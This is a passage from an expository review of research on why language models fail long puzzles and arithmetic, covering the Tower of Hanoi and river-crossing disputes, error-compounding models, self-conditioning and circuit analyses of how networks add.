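Shojaee and colleagues' original test included crossings with six or more pairs and a boat for three people. No sequence of trips solves these, so the test marked models wrong for not solving them. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues state that a boat for two can carry at most three pairs across, a boat for three at most five, and a boat for four or more any number.

In their revision, Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases and argued that their finding stands because most models already fail with three pairs. This is a good reply to the charge that impossible puzzles caused the collapse. The length of the solution cannot be the cause either, because three pairs need only 11 crossings.

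A published chain of thought for a puzzle with only two actor-agent pairs shows one kind of failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected a legal position because it overlooked that an actor's own agent was on the same bank. It later accepted an illegal position and declared its solution correct. The model tried out moves and checked them against the rule, as a search does, but it applied the rule wrongly.

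Shojaee and colleagues consider it significant that Claude almost always solved the 31-move tower with 5 disks but failed on the 11-move crossing. They suggest that solutions to larger crossings are rarer on the web. The crossing has fewer arrangements to search, at most 2⁷ = 128 for three pairs and a boat, compared with 3⁵ = 243 for 5 disks. But the tower requires no search if you know the recursive rule, because the rule fixes every move, while the crossing requires trying trips that may lead nowhere. Claude's results would look the same whether it had memorized the tower's solution or could follow a known rule but searched unreliably.

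Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test using only solvable crossings, with ten attempts at each. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with boats for two or four people, even with 100 pairs. It did worst and used the most tokens with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of trips work. So accuracy did not simply fall as the puzzles grew, and some reasoning models can solve the three-pair crossing that most of the earlier models failed.

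The 100-pair puzzle is easier than its size suggests. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, repeating this until everyone is across. Every actor stays with their own agent throughout, so no search is necessary, and the whole crossing takes 197 trips. Gemini could evidently repeat a simple rule about 200 times without an error, although it could not complete the 255 moves of an 8-disk tower. Tracking a growing number of pairs that always travel together is much easier than tracking disks that keep changing pegs.

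### Supplying the algorithm

If the models failed because they could not find a solution, telling them how to solve the puzzle should help. Shojaee and colleagues added the recursive procedure for the Tower of Hanoi to the prompt, and accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. They see this as a sign that the models have trouble following logical steps as well as devising a plan.

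The simplest explanation is that the models already had the procedure, so supplying it again would add nothing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's published chain of thought for 2 disks describes the puzzle as a classic and includes both the formula 2ⁿ − 1 and the recursion. If so, the models failed in executing the procedure, where small slips could add up over hundreds of moves or the model could lose track of the disks. That is a limitation, but it is not evidence that the models lacked the algorithm and had matched patterns instead.

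Shojaee and colleagues tried to answer this objection by repeating the experiment with Checker Jumping, a puzzle the models are less likely to have known. Again the instructions did not help. However, the procedure they supplied tells the solver to try every possible move of every checker and backtrack from dead ends. A model that follows it still has to search, probably more laboriously than one that spots the regular pattern in the solution. Only the tower experiment therefore tests whether models can carry out a solution without having to find it themselves.

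They also tested whether picking tokens partly at random caused the models' failures. DeepSeek-R1 did no better when it always took the most probable token. It collapsed at 8 disks, whereas with random choice it solved 18.2% of the 8-disk puzzles and collapsed at 9.

### Ten disks and twelve

Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote more than 100 correct moves for the Tower of Hanoi with 10 disks, but with 12 disks it made its first mistake before move 50. Shojaee and colleagues call this inconsistent, since a model that follows an algorithm should not go wrong sooner just because the full solution is longer.

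The puzzle's structure strengthens their point. Moving 12 disks to the third peg begins with moving 11 to the second, which begins with moving 10 to the third. The first 1,023 moves of the 12-disk solution are therefore identical to the complete 10-disk solution, so Claude could have written the same hundred moves again.

A procedure with a constant error rate would, on average, make its first error at the same point in both puzzles. That point varies a lot between attempts, so chance may explain part of the gap. If chance doesn't explain all of it, Claude must have worked differently on the larger puzzle. It may have been less careful with an answer that was going to be very long. Shorter thinking alone doesn't obviously explain the gap, because on the largest puzzles the versions without extended thinking sometimes got further before their first error than the reasoning models did.

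This comparison changes only the size of the puzzle in the prompt and keeps the required moves the same, whereas in the collapse both change. It shows that a model that succeeds on one puzzle size may fail on the same steps in another. It does not show whether the model switched from a sound procedure to a careless one or never had a single procedure.

### Programs and one-step agents

Khan and colleagues argue that the test measured the effect of not letting the models run programs. Few people would write out thousands of moves by hand if they could run a program. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed on river crossings such as moving five pairs in a boat that holds three, and it sometimes declared solvable puzzles impossible. When they could run Python code, both o4-mini and the older GPT-4o solved crossings with up to five pairs. They typically wrote a breadth-first search, a program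 that examines every position reachable in one trip, then every position reachable in two, and so on until it finds the goal.

With 20 pairs and a boat that holds four, that search becomes too large. GPT-4o took a faulty shortcut and gave a wrong answer. The first plan from o4-mini was also wrong, but the model simulated it, found that it failed, and switched to ferrying complete pairs. This is a single case, but it fits the definition of search because the model generated two strategies and rejected one after testing it.

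Shojaee and colleagues respond that they wanted to examine the models' own reasoning. Programs for these puzzles are well known and probably occur in the training data, so running one would reveal little about that reasoning. They are right if the question is which procedure the network carries out, because a breadth-first search run in Python happens outside the transformer. Khan and colleagues are right about a different question, whether an AI system that includes the model can solve the puzzle. The model itself chooses and corrects the program, and a test without tools does not measure how well it does so.

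Language models can also get past the collapse without handing the puzzle to a program. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system of language models that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a model produces one move. The system collects answers for each move until one leads the others by a set number of votes, and it discards answers that show signs of confusion. The result shows that language models, with error correction, can produce individual moves reliably enough for a solution four thousand times as long as the one for 8 disks. People designed the division into steps and the voting, so the result does not show that a model would organize the work this way by itself.

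### Small models trained on the puzzles

Nobody outside the companies knows how many solved Tower of Hanoi or river-crossing puzzles a commercial model was trained on. Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, avoided this problem by training two small language models, T5 and GPT-2, on shortest solutions to the four puzzles. They trained the models on sizes 1 to 7 and tested generalization on sizes 8 to 10. The models received a position and the goal and had to produce the next position, which became the input for the following step.

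| Puzzle | Best accuracy on new puzzles of sizes 1–7 | Best accuracy on sizes 8–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | 97.27% | 81.00% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 11.11% | 0% |
| Checker Jumping | 1.11% | 0.10% |
| River Crossing | 0% | 0% |

On Blocks World, T5 clearly learned something that extends to larger puzzles. Its accuracy was 84% with 8 and 9 blocks and 75% with 10. GPT-2, which has twice as many weights, solved about 20–25% of the puzzles in the trained range and none beyond it.

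The models scored zero in the last column on puzzles they had not learned even at the trained sizes, so those zeros are not failures of length generalization. T5 solved only one of the nine towers held back for validation, and that one had a single disk. In the few Checker Jumping puzzles that were solved, the starting position was already the goal. Mannem and colleagues attribute part of the trouble with the tower to errors that multiply over long solutions, but a tower of 2 disks takes only three moves. Too little data is a more likely reason, because there were only 42 towers of up to 7 disks, including those held back for validation.

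### Retests in 2026

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six reasoning models on nine kinds of puzzle at up to six levels of difficulty. The models again included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as well as the newer DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The table lists seven of the puzzles. Boolean satisfiability means setting each variable to true or false so that every logical condition in a list holds.

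| Puzzle | How far the models got |
|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | All solved levels 1 and 2; only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 held up at level 4 |
| River Crossing | GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro stayed reliable; the others often failed from level 2 |
| Checker Jumping | Several failed from level 2; GPT-5 Pro lasted longest |
| Boolean satisfiability | GPT-5 Pro solved all levels up to 6; most others failed from level 3 |
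| Water jugs | All solved levels 1 to 3; only Gemini 3 Pro solved level 4, and none solved level 5 |
| Rubik's Cube | All solved levels 1 to 3; only DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 6 |
| Sudoku | Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking solved even level 1 |

Overall, GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%, well ahead of the rest. Stronger models therefore still fail, but at higher difficulty. The order of the models also changes from puzzle to puzzle. GPT-5 Pro, the best overall, failed the Tower of Hanoi at a lower difficulty than DeepSeek V3.2 did, so the results do not suggest that a given model has one general depth at which it stops reasoning. In Sudoku, most models failed at the lowest level, so those failures were not a collapse with growing difficulty.

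Utsho and colleagues expected accuracy to decline gradually if the models reason algorithmically and to drop abruptly if they rely on heuristics. They found abrupt drops and concluded that the models use brittle heuristics. But under their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi, the chance of a complete solution falls sharply as disks are added, even if the chance of an error per move stays the same. A solver that follows the algorithm but occasionally makes an error should therefore also show an abrupt drop, which undermines the test.

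Newer reasoning models do not always reduce their effort on harder puzzles, although the findings of 2025 had seemed to suggest that reasoning models do. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) studied how Gemini 3.0 Pro solves block-stacking problems and found that its thinking tokens increased in proportion to the complexity of the plan. The model also did well when the researchers disguised the problem. They infer that it works through the stacks step by step, following the dependencies between blocks. The steady growth in tokens is better evidence for this than the summaries of the model's reasoning, since a model's description of its method can be wrong.

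Models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, probably have higher thresholds than GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. In Mohsenvand's test, Gemini 4 Argon and three other models got 20-digit products right, which takes more operations than the 255 moves of the tower on which the models of 2025 failed. But multiplication is a different task, so we can't infer from these scores how many disks would make the same models fail.

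METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reports that public models complete half of a set of mostly software tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. At one move per second, a person could finish a 10-disk Tower of Hanoi in 17 minutes. But someone writing software can run it, find mistakes and correct them, while one illegal move in the puzzle ruins the whole attempt and can't be corrected. A model may therefore complete a day's programming and still fail a puzzle that takes minutes, and neither result predicts the other.

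## Can a model follow the right procedure and still fail on long instances?

A system that follows the right procedure but occasionally makes a mistake will fail most problems once they are long enough. Whether real models fail this way depends on the kind of mistakes they make, which has to be determined by experiment.

### Small errors over many steps

If a system gets each step wrong with probability ε, regardless of what happened on earlier steps, and never corrects a mistake, its probability of completing n steps without an error is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.01, that is 61% for 50 steps, 37% for 100 and 13% for 200.

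Sinha and colleagues solve this formula for the length of the longest task that a system completes with a given success rate s. If p is the accuracy per step, the length is ln(s) / ln(p). At 99% accuracy per step, the success rate falls to one half after 69 steps, and at 99.9% after 693. On a ten-step test these two systems score 90% and 99%, but on a 1,000-step test they score 0.004% and 37%. Someone who saw only the longer test might conclude that just one of the systems had learned the procedure.

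Dziri and colleagues prove two results of this kind in *Faith and Fate*. One is about separate calculations whose results the solver then combines. In long multiplication, each digit of one factor produces a row, and the solver adds the rows. Dziri and colleagues assume that each row is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and that the solver always adds the rows correctly. Errors in several rows could cancel out, so they also assume that wrong rows give the right total with a probability below some small number cₙ. Then, for n rows,

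P(correct) < cₙ + (1 − ε)ⁿ(1 − cₙ).

If cₙ shrinks exponentially as n grows, as they argue it does in multiplication, accuracy tends to zero.

The other result is about chains in which every step works on the result of the previous one, like the stored sums in dynamic programming. A step with the right input goes wrong with probability ε. A step with a wrong input happens to produce the right value with probability c at most. If sₙ is the chance of having the right value after n steps,

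sₙ ≤ (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁).

As n grows, the upper limit on accuracy approaches c / (c + ε). Dziri and colleagues argue that c is usually far smaller than ε, because a wrong input rarely leads to the right output by luck, so the limit is close to zero.

Neither proof depends on how the system computes a step. Dziri and colleagues note that the results hold for any highly accurate estimator. That includes a network that learned the algorithm but occasionally makes errors when executing it.

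### What repair changes

The second result depends heavily on c. Dziri and colleagues treat c as the chance of getting back to the right value by luck, but a system that checks its work can also get there by correcting its errors. The table treats their inequality as an equation, with ε = 0.01.

| Chance per step of returning to the right value | Right after 50 steps | After 100 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
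| 0 | 61% | 37% | 13% |
| 1% | 68% | 57% | 51% |
| 10% | 91% | 91% | 91% |

Length hardly matters in the last row. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model that adds a state of permanent failure. In that model, long-run survival depends mainly on how quickly the system detects and repairs its errors.

Language models repair some of their mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (2026) studied agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by acting on a computer. On web tasks, the agents recovered without help from 66 of 201 errors (33%), though some recoveries took dozens of steps. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models recovered from errors two to three times as often as ordinary models on some tests. On others, such as MathVista's picture-based math questions, both kinds recovered about equally often, and the reasoning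 models did better because they made fewer errors.

A model can also be trained directly to correct its own errors. In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025), the researchers randomly corrupted some of a network's intermediate values during training, so the network could do well only by learning to detect and correct the corrupted values.

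### Errors that cross a threshold

Many accuracy curves stay near 100% for a while and then drop steeply, instead of following (1 − ε)ⁿ. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) proposes a mechanism that would produce this shape without any breakdown of reasoning.

One explanation treats the real model as a copy, with slightly wrong weights, of an ideal transformer that carries out the procedure perfectly. At each step, the real model computes a list of numbers that differs a little from the ideal one. It then picks the token closest to its list, so it makes a mistake only when the size of the difference exceeds a threshold, τ. Attention always gives some weight to irrelevant tokens, and each of them adds a little to the difference, so longer tasks bring the model closer to the threshold.

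To get a formula, Raju and Netrapalli assume that the largest difference in a run has q independent components. Each component follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²c²ᵅ, where c is the length of the task. If the contributions of the irrelevant tokens are unrelated, they partly cancel out and α is 1/2. If they all push in the same direction, α is 1, the value that Raju and Netrapalli adopt. The run is correct if the largest difference stays below the threshold, which has the probability

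a = γ(q/2, q / (2rc²ᵅ)) / Γ(q/2), where r = qσ²/τ².

Here γ(s, y) is the integral of tˢ⁻¹e⁻ᵗ from 0 to y, and Γ(s) is the same integral from 0 to infinity. With α fixed, the only parameters left to fit to the data are r, which measures the noise, and q, which they interpret as roughly the number of plausible wrong tokens.

For q = 2 and α = 1, the formula simplifies to a = 1 − exp(−1 / (rc²)). For r = 0.0001, the table compares this formula with a constant slip rate that gives the same accuracy at length 100.

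| Task length c | Threshold formula | Constant slip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,000 | 0.25% | 0.01% |

The error grows from the start and often exceeds the threshold by the middle column. The model itself does not change there, although someone who saw only the first three rows might think it stops reasoning at that point.

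On very long tasks, the threshold formula predicts a slower decline in accuracy than a constant slip rate does. When c is large, y = q / (2rc²ᵅ) is close to zero and e⁻ᵗ is close to 1 over the whole range of the integral, so γ(q/2, y) is approximately (2/q) × y^(q/2). Since y is proportional to c^(−2α), accuracy is approximately proportional to c^(−αq). In the example this is c⁻², so doubling the length from 1,000 to 2,000 cuts accuracy to about a quarter. The main text of the paper gives the exponent as −2αq, which would cut accuracy to about a sixteenth, but the derivation in its appendix gives −αq.

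### Eight tasks and one exception

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 with about 200,000 prompts. The eight tasks were reversing a list, applying a chain of linear formulas, the dynamic programming problem from *Faith and Fate*, the Tower of Hanoi, multiplication, binary addition, and decimal addition with and without a prescribed algorithm. The formula matched most of the curves well, but they report that a constant, independent error rate does not.

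Their Tower of Hanoi test removes two explanations for the collapse that Shojaee and colleagues observed. The puzzle stayed the same size, at ten disks, and only the number of moves the model had to write varied. The prompt also contained a rule that fixes every move, so the model did not have to plan. To find which disk to move, the model writes the move number in binary and finds the position of the rightmost 1. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, and its rightmost 1 is in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Each disk always travels around the pegs in the same direction. The disks had shuffled labels, so a model that had memorized the usual list of moves would at least have had to translate it into the new labels.

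Accuracy still collapsed as the list of moves grew, following the predicted curve. According to the fit, accuracy falls to 50% at roughly 40 moves for DeepSeek R1, 70 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 130 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Raju and Netrapalli conclude that the collapse comes from small random errors adding up, not from a failure of reasoning.

The exception was ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the formula failed completely. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that this model uses different methods for numbers of different lengths, so it has no single ideal procedure to approximate. To test this, they wrote a prompt that avoids the word "addition" and tells the model to split both numbers into digits, reverse them, pair them up, add each pair, carry, and put the result back together. With this prompt, Pro's accuracy followed the formula. If their explanation is right, the most accurate of the three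 models did not use one algorithm for ordinary addition, although it could follow one when given the steps.

### Does a good fit rule out pattern matching?

The shape of an accuracy curve that starts high and then drops does not identify the mechanism behind it, because a formula with two adjustable parameters can match many such curves. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured 19 of these curves for models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on tasks of adding numbers, replacing every letter in a string with the next one, and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. A constant, independent error rate fit none of them, but four different two-parameter formulas fit about equally well.

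Raju and Netrapalli's own fits have the same limitation. Setting α to 1/2 works about as well as setting it to 1, so we can't tell from the data whether the contributions to the error cancel out or reinforce each other. Some values of q are also hard to interpret. In binary addition, each position has only one possible wrong digit, yet the fitted values of q range from 5.2 to 9.5. For Pro's addition with the prescribed algorithm, q is 0.56, which can't be a number of wrong tokens.

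A model could produce a similar curve without following the right procedure. It might only estimate its carries, as the errors that Bie and colleagues found suggest, and its estimates might get less accurate as the numbers get longer. The good fit therefore shows that a system following the right procedure could produce the collapse, but not that these models follow it. The Tower of Hanoi prompt that supplies the rule is better evidence, because it makes the right procedure available and leaves little reason to use another.

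If the errors come from stray attention, labels that make the digits easier to tell apart should reduce them. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each factor as a polynomial, so that a 7 in the hundreds place becomes 7x², and then multiply the polynomials. With this prompt, Flash was more accurate than Pro with the ordinary one. But the polynomial prompt also requires many more written steps, which may explain part of the gain. The ordinary prompt requires only the partial products and their sum, much like the scratchpads in *Faith and Fate*.

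### One bit of memory

*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) studies attention errors in a task simple enough to have few other sources of error. The input alternates between instructions and bits. "Write" stores the bit that follows it, "ignore" leaves the memory unchanged, and after "read" the network has to produce the stored bit. For "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read", the answer is 0. A two-layer transformer can represent this task exactly.

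Liu and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on strings of 512 symbols in which about 80% of the instructions were "ignore". It seemed perfect on new strings of the same kind, but made rare errors on strings of the same length with 98% or only 10% "ignore" instructions. The error rate varied between training runs and even within a single run. An LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, made no errors in any of 100 runs after training on a twentieth of the data.

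The transformers usually retrieved the right bit across very long gaps, and they also made mistakes when the last "write" was close by, so a rule such as "look only at the last few tokens" would not explain these results. Liu and colleagues suggest that attention sometimes spreads too thinly over the string and sometimes settles firmly on the wrong "write". They trained more than 10,000 transformers with different settings. Methods that sharpen attention reduced the errors by about a factor of ten, but never reliably to zero. Adding the unusual strings to the training data worked much better, and 6 of 25 networks trained this way made no detectable error.

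Every string had the same length, so the failures cannot come from a longer chain of steps. A forward pass is deterministic, so a given network makes the same mistake every time it receives the same string. In the formulas the errors are random, but they look random only because the researchers draw the strings at random. One could say that such a network follows the right rule with lapses or that it follows a slightly wrong rule. Either way, it retrieves a stored bit by a general method, and nothing suggests that it memorized strings.

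### Errors that breed errors

Sinha and colleagues tested large language models on a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model receives one word and adds its number to a running total. Almost all the models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when it had to answer without a chain of thought, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

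Sinha and colleagues also scored each update by whether it was right given the model's previous total, so that an old mistake would not count again. The updates still got worse over time. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors. When all the earlier answers were right, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100, while smaller ones had become less accurate. Models of every size made more new errors when the earlier answers contained more errors, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. This may happen because models learn in training to continue a text in the same manner, so a text full of mistakes is likely to be continued with more mistakes.

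A system that carried out the procedure would not behave like this, since adding a number to a total requires only the number and the total. Self-conditioning is therefore evidence that these models were partly imitating the text in their context. Qwen3 models with chains of thought did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their chains of thought did not refer back to those answers.

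*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports a similar pattern in unaltered chains of thought, with errors in 3.1% of steps after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. In these chains, a difficult stretch of a problem could have caused both errors, rather than one error causing the next. Sinha and colleagues ruled out that explanation in their experiment by inserting the errors themselves.

However, self-conditioning cannot explain why flawless runs become rare, because until the first mistake the model has no earlier mistake to imitate. If εᵢ is the error rate at step i when all previous steps were right, the chance of a flawless run is (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)…(1 − εₙ), which does not depend on what happens after a mistake. If flawless runs decline faster than a constant error rate would produce, the error rate must rise even when all previous steps were right. Hou and colleagues infer from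 their steep curves that errors at different steps depend on each other, but independent errors that are more frequent on longer inputs would give the same curves. Self-conditioning matters when a model can still recover from a mistake, because it makes recovery less likely.

A chain of thought also greatly extends how much a model can do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the largest number of words whose values a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, even the largest models could add no more than six. With one, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the error rate per step were constant, GPT-5's result would mean about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps.

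### Skipped steps

A model can also fail by not carrying out all the steps. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 openly available models procedures of 5 to 95 arithmetic steps and told them to write out every step. A typical step adds or multiplies two earlier results. The average accuracy of the first answer fell from 63% for 5 steps to 20% for 95.

This decline is much slower than it would be if models made errors at a constant rate per step. In that case, a 63% chance of completing 5 steps without an error would imply a chance of about 0.015% for 95 steps. But the average covers models with overall scores between 1.5% and 60%, and both easy and hard operations. The strong models and easy operations keep the average up on long procedures, so it is a poor guide to how any one model makes errors.

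As the procedures got longer, the models more often wrote fewer steps than the procedure contained. From 5 to 95 steps, the share of such answers rose by 54 percentage points for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and by 3 for gpt-oss-120b. The share of outputs with an answer in the required format fell by 25 points on average, and models almost never corrected a wrong first answer later in the same output. Panda and colleagues attribute most errors on long procedures to incomplete execution rather than wrong arithmetic.

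That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. They counted steps by searching for labels such as "Step 7", which misses steps in any other format, and gpt-oss-120b often gave its answer without showing any steps. Some products also reached 10¹⁹⁰, so long procedures could involve harder arithmetic, not just more of it. Average accuracy also fell by 24 points when steps could use results from up to seven steps back, which suggests that the models had trouble finding the right earlier value.

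### Random slips and consistent faults

Repeating a single step many times can show whether a model errs at random or has a consistent fault. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the complete strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and for Checker Jumping, then asked for one move at a time, showing only the current position. On towers of up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% at every step. When such errors vary from one attempt to the next, a vote among several attempts removes most of them. The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* relied on such voting to complete its million moves.

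Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that errors usually do vary in this way. They add that only about 5–10% of tokens depend on distant parts of the text, so a formula that gives every token the same chance of failure overstates the decline.

Checker Jumping gave a different result. The models made almost no errors in most positions, but with 12 or more checkers of each color, o4-mini got a few positions wrong more than half the time. The newer GPT-5.2 did the same with 15. Voting can't fix these errors because the majority is wrong. The difficult positions were largely different for each model, so the puzzle itself does not make them hard. Pushkin and Abbé corrected many of these errors by having the model work out eight moves ahead and combining several attempts. This way, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 checkers of each color, whereas asking for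 one move at a time had failed beyond 11.

The tower results are what one would expect from a model that follows the supplied rule but occasionally makes a mistake. A model that has the rule in its prompt and still gets the same position wrong in most attempts is probably misreading the position or applying a different rule there. Occasional mistakes and repeated errors at the same position both make the share of solved puzzles fall as the puzzles grow, so the overall score does not distinguish them.

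## What do the internal circuits of arithmetic models show?

Examining a network while it runs sometimes lets researchers tell apart two procedures that produce the same scores. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and neurons, which process the information at each position. The components that together carry out a task form a circuit.

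### Testing a claim about a circuit

Researchers can use probing to test whether a network works out the last digit of 36 + 59 in one of its middle layers. They train a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, to predict the last digit from that layer's activations. If the formula also works for new addition problems, the activations contain the digit, though the network may not use it.

Replacing activations tests whether the network uses the information they carry. Wang and colleagues used this method to find the intermediate entity in two-step questions. In arithmetic, if researchers run the network on 36 + 59 but insert activations from 32 + 59 that affect only the last digit, the answer should change from 95 to 91.

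Researchers can also remove a component by setting its output to zero or to its average over many questions. If accuracy falls, the network needed that component. If they remove everything except the proposed circuit and accuracy stays high, the circuit is sufficient. To show how the circuit works, which neither test does, researchers need a description precise enough to predict its activations.

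### Addition on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives such a description for a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. This means subtracting 113 from any sum of 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon fitted these, but took about 10,000 passes through the training data to answer nearly all the others correctly. Such delayed generalization is called grokking.

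The network represents each number as a rotation. In one of these rotations, each unit is 14/113 of a full turn. Ignoring whole turns, 100 is at 44/113 of a turn and 50 is at 22/113. Adding them gives 66/113, which is also the position of 37. Because 113 units make exactly 14 full turns, 150 and 37 have the same position, and no separate step is necessary to subtract 113.

The network stores a rotation as a cosine and a sine, and combines two of them with a rule from trigonometry. With w = 2π × 14/113,

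cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).

A similar rule holds for the sine. Each possible answer c receives the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is right. A single rotation separates the answers poorly, because an answer that is 8 too high can still score 0.998. The network adds up the scores from five rotations, which make 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 full turns over 113 units. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is 8 too high scores only 1.4.

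Nanda and colleagues tested this description by replacing the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with values from its trigonometric formulas. Accuracy did not change. Removing any of the five rotations from the output made the network much worse, while removing everything else made it slightly better.

They also traced how the circuit developed. During the first 1,400 passes, the network fitted its training pairs without the five rotations. Over the next 8,000, it increasingly relied on them, but its accuracy on unseen pairs remained low. Accuracy rose only afterwards, as a training penalty on large weights eliminated the memorized answers. The network therefore contained much of a general procedure for thousands of passes while still failing on new pairs, so those failures did not show that it had only memorized answers.

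The final procedure is exact, but it can't be tested on longer problems because each number from 0 to 112 has its own token and there is no token for 113. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can produce different circuits for the same task.

### Partial rules in language models

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the procedure that four language models use for arithmetic and found a large collection of partial rules. Their main example, Llama3-8B, reads every number up to 1,000 as a single token, so after "226 − 68 =" it must produce 158 in one forward pass, without seeing separate digits.

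Experiments that replaced activations showed that a few attention heads copy information about the numbers and the operation to the last position, where neurons in the later layers produce the answer. This circuit alone retained 96% of the model's performance, by a measure based on the score of the right answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough.

Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. One is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to features such as whether the first number is even. Each neuron raises the right answer's score only slightly, but together they usually make it the highest. When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons that followed one type of rule, accuracy on the questions where it applied fell from 95% to 66% on average. Other rules still supported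 the right answer, so accuracy did not fall further.

Questions the model got wrong had more applicable rules on average than questions it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a lack of rules. However, the rules gave the right answer slightly less total support on the questions it got wrong. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, the rules developed gradually from the earliest stage of training at which it could do arithmetic, with no sign that they replaced an earlier mechanism.

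Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorized answers. The removal experiments are good evidence that the neurons matter, but sorting them into separate rules is partly the researchers' choice. They defined the rule types after looking at activation patterns, and counted a neuron as following a rule if its pattern's overlap with the rule exceeded 0.6. They acknowledge that human categories may not match the model's, and that models that read numbers digit by digit might work differently.

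### 36 + 59 by two paths

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, with one path for the rough size of the sum and another for its last digit. They built a replacement model that approximates Claude's neurons with 30 million more interpretable components, called features, and traced which features influenced the answer.

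| Stage | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the combination | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 |
| Describe the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The two paths together give the right answer because 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Neither path carries a 1. The rough estimate only has to be closer to 95 than to 85. If the estimate were 89, the same method would give 85, which is also the result of adding the columns and forgetting the carry. An error that looks like a forgotten carry therefore doesn't prove that the model was carrying.

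The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active outside plain sums. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped predict the publication year, 1995, which is the volume number plus 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, Claude's own prediction changed to 1998, so the feature is not just an artifact of the replacement model. But they say their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The feature's use in citations also shows that an operation can generalize widely across contexts without helping with longer numbers.

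### Rules or rotations?

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes that large language models also add by rotation, representing each number as a point on a helix, a curve that circles an axis while moving along it. The position around the circle gives a remainder, such as the last digit, and the position along the axis gives the number's size. At some layers, a helix with nine parameters fitted the activations better than a general statistical summary with 27 dimensions.

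A single mechanism could fit both descriptions. On a circle with ten positions, 36 and 59 are at 6/10 and 9/10 of a turn. Adding these gives one and a half turns, which ends at the position for 5. A neuron that responds to this position would look like a rule for sums ending in 5. A second circle with 100 positions would give the sum, 95, if it were exact and the sum's approximate size if it were noisy.

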